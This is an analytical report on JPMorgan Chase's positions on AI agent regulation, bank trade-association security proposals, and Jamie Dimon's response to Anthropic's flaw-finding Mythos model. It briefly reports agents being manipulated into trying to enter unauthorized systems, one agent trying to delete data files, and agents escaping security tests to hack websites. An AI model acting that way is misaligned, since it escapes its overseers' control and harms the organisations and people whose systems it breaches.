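Suppose JPMorgan Chase rates the customer-facing agent as low-risk because changing an address moves no money, and decides that occasional spot checks are enough. An examiner who thinks the rating is too low would get limited help from the letter. The bank says fairly firmly that firms "should" make agents' actions attributable, evaluate agents and assign human accountability. But it generally says that firms "should consider" containment, least privilege, checks at the moment of action, escalation boundaries and the ability to halt an agent, so a firm could consider a shutdown control, decide against it and still have followed the advice.

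The firmer practices at least produce evidence. An examiner could ask for the risk assessment, the test results, the agent's logs and the name of the person responsible, and compare them with what the agent did. If the assessment required human approval for address changes and the agent had made them without it, the bank would have difficulty defending itself. If the bank had followed a poor assessment, the examiner would find it harder to act and would need a standard from outside the bank, such as a consumer protection or privacy law, or the regulators' general authority over unsafe practices.

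Neither the FSB's practices nor the current U.S. guidance fully provides that standard. The FSB cannot bind banks, although the law firm Skadden judged in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) that its practices were likely to influence supervisors. SR 26-2 does not cover agents, and the OCC's November framework is not binding either. An examiner can therefore more easily challenge a bank for ignoring its own assessment than for writing a lenient one.

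Regulators could narrow this gap by requiring, for example, that any agent able to act on a customer's account have a named owner, a reliable record of its actions and a tested way to stop it. The bank recommends versions of all three but has not proposed making them mandatory. Such a rule would still let the bank choose its technical methods, which is the freedom it argues for most clearly.

### The trade associations' plan for agent security

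BPI and the American Bankers Association had made a related proposal in March 2026, in a joint reply to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had requested information on protecting agents from tampering and abuse. They asked for voluntary, technology-neutral guidance, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the center received more than 930 comments.

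*Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides* describes a "nutrition label" that would list an agent's purpose, the data it depends on and its safeguards. Institutions would share the label under controlled conditions to avoid exposing sensitive details. The associations also wanted non-binding model designs and practice guides for connecting automated systems securely, monitoring them and rapidly shutting them down when they attempt higher-risk actions. These guides would help a firm establish which system was acting, what it had permission to do and what records existed if something went wrong.

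JPMorgan Chase and the associations both cover identity, authority, records and shutdown in their letters, and both resist rigid requirements. The associations wrote four months earlier, but these ideas are common in computer security, so the similarity does not show whether the bank helped write the joint letter or later borrowed from it. The bank's footnote supporting many trade association comments concerned the FSB consultation and does not endorse the letter to NIST.

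The two proposals differ most on suppliers. A voluntary label would help a bank compare agents if suppliers chose to complete it. JPMorgan Chase wanted policymakers to set expectations for suppliers, which would put more pressure on a company that preferred to disclose little. Suppliers could still use the label under the bank's approach, as a standard way to provide the information.

### The FSB's final report

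The FSB published its final report on October 15, 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB kept the 12 practices, which remain voluntary, and after the consultation added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risks. Larger firms, and those that use AI in critical functions, may need more extensive safeguards. The report also describes how a large life insurance company found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter unauthorized systems, and that one agent tried to delete data files.

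JPMorgan Chase had written about all four of the subjects that the FSB expanded, and the flexible approach suits the bank. This is only weak evidence that the bank influenced the FSB. The draft was voluntary and proportionate before the bank commented, and the FSB had asked every respondent whether the draft dealt adequately with agents. The FSB received more than 120 replies, so several respondents probably raised the same points.

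JPMorgan Chase seems to have made less progress on minimum controls for suppliers. According to DIGIT's summary of the final practice on third parties, financial institutions should manage their dependence on outside AI providers, considering factors such as transparency, data quality and business continuity. The bank that buys a system is therefore mainly responsible for it, even when the supplier holds the information the bank needs.

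## Jamie Dimon, Anthropic's Mythos model and the response to AI cyber risk

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a small group of companies, including JPMorgan Chase, access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Since then Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, has praised Anthropic's caution, called for controls on who can use such models and recruited other chief executives to a coalition on the risks. He has also reportedly complained about having to buy protection from the companies that build the technology.

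### Why a model that finds flaws matters to a bank

Much of the software a bank runs comes from outside, including operating systems, browsers and free open-source components that thousands of other companies also use. Any of it may contain mistakes that nobody has noticed. Defenders try to find and report these mistakes, and install repairs known as patches, before attackers find them and use them to break in. An AI model that makes the search easier helps whichever side acts on the results sooner.

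Defenders are often slower than attackers. A bank has to test a patch before installing it, because a faulty one could stop payments, and it may have thousands of machines to update. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine. JPMorganChase's technology leaders wrote in *200 days into the frontier* (2026), a November 2 post, that the discovery of flaws and the automation of attacks were moving "at warp speed" but that repair was not. They also warned that outdated technology could become a liability overnight.

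Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that an earlier model had found about 20 flaws in the Firefox browser and that Mythos had found almost 300. Anthropic had identified tens of thousands of flaws across all software, but had not announced many of them because software makers had fixed only a small fraction. Amodei guessed that other AI labs were one to three months behind and Chinese developers perhaps six to twelve, which was roughly the time left for repairs. That estimate may have been too long, since Lichtenberg noted that OpenAI had already released a model that did almost as well as Mythos in a British government test of a complete cyberattack.

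### Early access and the Treasury meeting

Mythos became public by accident in March, when Fortune (2026) found a draft announcement in an unsecured data store. Software and financial shares fell sharply after Fortune reported Anthropic's concerns about the model. Anthropic limited access to about 40 companies when it launched Mythos in early April, according to *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (Azhar, Méndez and Thomas, 2026).

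Companies with early access, including JPMorgan Chase, Amazon and Apple, joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to secure the most important systems before similar models became available. *JPMorgan’s Dimon says new AI model create new cyber threats*, a brief summary of an Investing.com story, reported that the bank was testing Mythos. There appears to be no public account of what the bank found or whether it reported any flaws to the software's makers.

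On April 7, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of large banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) named Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. The officials had also invited Dimon, but he was unable to attend, and neither news agency gave a reason. They called the meeting at short notice, though many of the executives were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, the trade association that had interviewed Terah Lyons for its newsletter.

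Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions to defend their systems, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. They described no deadline, compulsory test or new rule. Some of them thought Powell's presence showed that officials saw a danger to the whole financial system. Without him, the meeting might have looked like part of the administration's existing dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply-chain risk.

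Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said three days later that Anthropic had agreed to hold back a public release until officials had "figured everything out". The Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks about Mythos the same day. Dimon's absence from the Washington meeting probably did JPMorgan Chase little harm, since the bank already had access to the model officials were warning about.

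### Dimon's case for controlled access

Dimon and Amodei appeared on stage together for the first time on May 5, in New York. The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked whether the "freakout" over AI-enabled cyberattacks was warranted, and neither man answered directly. Dimon said cyber risk had been the bank's biggest risk for years. He said companies used to have a week or two to install a patch and now might have minutes.

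The White House was considering an executive order that could have required government approval for new AI models, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Both men disliked the idea. Lichtenberg reported that they wanted a predictable process that treated all companies equally, let them keep releasing models every month and dealt only with the most serious risks. Dimon also complained that eight regulators kept asking his bank the same questions.

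Dimon was more positive about what Anthropic had done voluntarily. Banking Dive reported that he thought the company was right to inform the government and then launch Project Glasswing, and that he said other banks should have access too.

In June, the U.S. government intervened much more forcefully, ordering Anthropic on national security grounds to deny foreign nationals access to its two leading models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had to cut off access worldwide. The government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic added safeguards, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan CEO Dimon says Anthropic’s Mythos AI risks are a ‘real issue’* (2026). It is unclear whether JPMorgan Chase lost access to the models or, if it did, for how long.

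Dimon made his best-known remark on the subject on July 15, on a panel with President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at Senator Dave McCormick's defense and innovation summit in Pennsylvania. He called the risks of Mythos a "real issue", said the government was on top of it, and argued for controls on access because "you're giving ballistic missiles to individuals with Mythos". FStech's *Jamie Dimon likens Claude Mythos risks to giving civilians ‘ballistic missiles’* added that, in Dimon's view, the limits were meant to contain the damage from a widespread release, not to exclude small banks.

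The missile comparison conveys the danger but is a poor guide to policy, because almost nobody outside the armed forces has a good use for a ballistic missile, while every company that runs software could use help finding the flaws in it. Dimon's position is milder than the comparison, since he wants a gradual release that eventually reaches other banks. It is also compatible with what he said in May, because a government can limit who uses a dangerous model without approving every new one. But somebody has to decide which users to trust, and Dimon does not seem to have said who, or how a small bank would qualify.

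### What the tenfold claim rests on

In a Bloomberg TV interview, Dimon said that AI-related cyber risk had risen tenfold, especially since the release of Mythos. The News International's *Jamie Dimon warns Anthropic Mythos sent AI cyber risk up ‘10-fold’* (2026) reported the claim on October 7 without supporting data, and no figures from the bank have been found to support it.

The claim is hard to test because "risk" could refer to attempted attacks, the number of known flaws or the money a bank expects to lose. These don't necessarily rise together. Amodei's Firefox figures show roughly a fifteenfold increase in flaws found, but they describe one program, and each flaw becomes less dangerous once somebody repairs it. JPMorgan Chase presumably knows how many attacks it detects and how quickly it installs patches, so it could publish better evidence. Until it does, the tenfold figure is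 best read as Dimon's judgment that the danger has grown a lot.

Dimon had reasons for concern besides Mythos. In the preceding months, AI agents from several developers had escaped from security tests and hacked companies and government websites. Even so, he said he was "not going to get hysterical" over whether AI threatened human existence, and that the bank was working to fix the problem.

### Fire extinguishers from arsonists

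Dimon sounded less patient with the AI companies at a November event, where he compared using frontier models for cyber defense to buying a fire extinguisher from arsonists, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan CEO Links Frontier AI Use to Higher Cyber-Defense Costs* (2026). The Financial Times published the remark on December 6 and attributed it to people familiar with what he had said, according to *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头* (董, 2026), a Chinese account of the story. Dimon spoke days after a major outage in JPMorgan Chase's consumer business.

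The heads of two other large banks also privately resented paying AI companies to help fix weaknesses that AI had exposed. One chief executive's bank had switched to cheaper models for nearly everything except this work. An executive at a large U.S. bank expected the upgrades to cost more than the bank would save from the AI productivity gains it had promised.

The National Security Agency warned that AI companies' discoveries posed a serious threat to encryption. Boston Consulting Group estimated that replacing encryption systems in a hurry could cost banks worldwide $25 billion, compared with about $12 billion for an orderly transition.

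The comparison with arsonists is only partly fair. People wrote the flaws that Mythos found in Firefox and the major operating systems, and a skilled attacker might have found them without AI. Anthropic also gave defenders a head start, and Amodei called the delayed release of Mythos "pro-safety and commercially costly". But AI companies did make flaws easier to find, so even a bank that never wanted the technology would have to pay for defense. These companies now earn money from customers who have to respond.

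Banks can't easily refuse to use AI. At an Axios event in December, Bill Gates said that AI would eventually monitor for cyberattacks, and that switching it off would also switch off the defenses (Pringle, 2026, *Jamie Dimon says using AI for protection is like ‘buying a fire*).

### The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure

Reuters reported on August 5 that Dimon had personally called the heads of large banks and technology companies to invite them to join a group on AI risk. He was expanding the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a non-profit launched in February 2026 that grew out of a decade-old working group for finance, energy and telecommunications. Its nine founding members were AIG, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy, Consolidated Edison, JPMorgan Chase, Lumen Technologies, Mastercard, Southern Company and Xcel Energy.

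The founders were reacting partly to the government's retreat from this work. During 2025 the Trump administration had cut the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and abolished a council through which companies and officials could meet privately without antitrust concerns. Cybersecurity Dive's *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (2026) described an 18-month plan with four parts:

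- studying how essential services in different industries depend on one another
- preparing a joint response to several emergencies at once, such as a natural disaster during a major cyberattack
- helping the government to counter attackers, partly by sharing more information
- advising policymakers on laws and regulations

The alliance's chairman at the time was Ben Flatgard, who leads cybersecurity policy at JPMorgan Chase.

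AI was the main purpose of the expansion, though it was not prominent in that plan. Dimon and the other leaders wanted companies to develop a shared understanding of how they used AI, what could go wrong and which safeguards they needed. They would coordinate with federal regulators on these questions, according to Almazora (2026), in *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking*. FStech's *JPMorgan chief ‘scouting CEOs for cross-sector AI group’* (2026) said the effort was intended to produce advice to the Trump administration that would guide policy. Neither account of the Reuters report names the regulators or explains how the coordination would work. Almazora also mentions a separate effort by banks to test frontier models for security weaknesses.

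Accounts differ on how many companies had signed up by August. Almazora wrote that the effort had "drawn" more than 40, whereas MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* described only outreach to more than 40. On September 29, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) announced that it had nearly fifty companies in six sectors, with Dimon as chair. The original target for completing the group had been the end of the year.

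The technology members include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. The financial members are large national companies, and none is a community bank. The alliance promises to share what it learns with operators of all sizes. It also wants to make open-source code safer, which could help small banks more than membership would, because they use much of the same code.

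The first visible result came in November, when the alliance told chief executives to decide which assets mattered most and to test how they would respond to and recover from an attack. Geller (2026), in *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*, reported that the alliance presented recent technology outages as a preview of a chaotic future. The advice is sensible, but most of it would have been just as sensible before Mythos. The alliance does not appear to have published any proposal on AI safeguards or an account of its work with regulators, though only two months had passed since the expansion.

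Some experts doubted how much such a group could do alone. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, told Cybersecurity Dive that private alliances might move faster than the government but lacked its intelligence and the antitrust protection companies once had. Errol Weiss, of the health industry's information-sharing center, warned that bypassing existing groups could confuse operators. CISA has since created ANCHOR-CI, a new framework for cooperation with industry, according to *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, July 2026). The framework may address part of Harrell's concern.

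### A second coalition, for companies that use AI

On November 19, JPMorgan Chase joined another new group, America's AI Deployer Council, which represents companies that use AI rather than build it. The other founders are FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, John Deere, Pfizer and United Airlines. In an open letter, the council complained that corporate America had been left out of discussions of AI policy. That claim is hard for JPMorgan Chase to make, since it belongs to the NIST consortium and Dimon had appeared beside the president four months earlier.

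The council has a better argument about information. In *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026), council adviser John Bailey says that AI companies must report incidents to regulators but need not tell the businesses using their models. In its July letter on AI agents, JPMorgan Chase had asked for better information from suppliers.

Bailey also worried about what would happen if a model were abruptly shut down over a safety problem after companies had built it into critical systems. The June restrictions had shown how suddenly access could end. This concern is in tension with Dimon's call for control, because a government that can keep a model from attackers can also cut off a bank's access. Limiting access before release would cause less disruption than withdrawing a model that businesses already depend on.

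### Who benefits from early access

Dimon argues for limits on access to Mythos as the head of a bank that already has access. This gives him useful experience, but also an interest in keeping the limits, since a restricted release can keep a valuable tool from JPMorgan's competitors as well as from criminals.

The bank's commercial relationship with Anthropic is unclear. In May, after several days of Anthropic announcements aimed at Wall Street, Lichtenberg called Dimon a "freshly-minted Anthropic partner" but gave no terms. The phrase could refer to little more than Glasswing and a contract to use Anthropic's models. Loans to AI developers, or fees for arranging their share sales, would also matter. Dimon's complaint about arsonists suggests that any such ties have not made him a reliable promoter of the industry.

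There is a good case for giving a few large institutions access first. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone at once, attackers would have received it on the same day as defenders. Large banks are also closely connected to other institutions, so a successful attack on one could spread, and giving a large bank early access protects more of the system than giving it to a small one. And when an early user finds a flaw in a common browser or operating system, the resulting patch protects everyone who installs it.

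The benefit is much narrower when JPMorgan Chase finds a flaw in software that only it uses. A small bank would gain nothing from that repair and would still have to search its own systems with weaker tools. JPMorgan Chase also needed help least. EMARKETER's *Dimon frames AI as a core strategic priority for JPMorgan* (2026) reported that the bank planned to spend $19.8 billion on technology in 2026 and warned of a widening gap between the leading banks and the rest.

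Smaller banks abroad may have had to prepare without the same tools, since the authorities' deadlines applied whether or not a bank could use Mythos. In May, Japanese authorities expected financial firms to start strengthening their defenses within about a month. On July 7, the European Central Bank ordered eurozone banks to draw up plans for defending against AI cyberattacks by the end of October.

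The case for a head start therefore weakens with time. A few weeks of restricted access can be enough to repair the worst flaws in shared software, but a year of it would mostly protect the companies on the list. Dimon's view that other banks should have access is reasonable if they get it soon. Many small banks rent their main systems from a few technology suppliers, so giving those suppliers early access could protect many banks without giving the model to each one.
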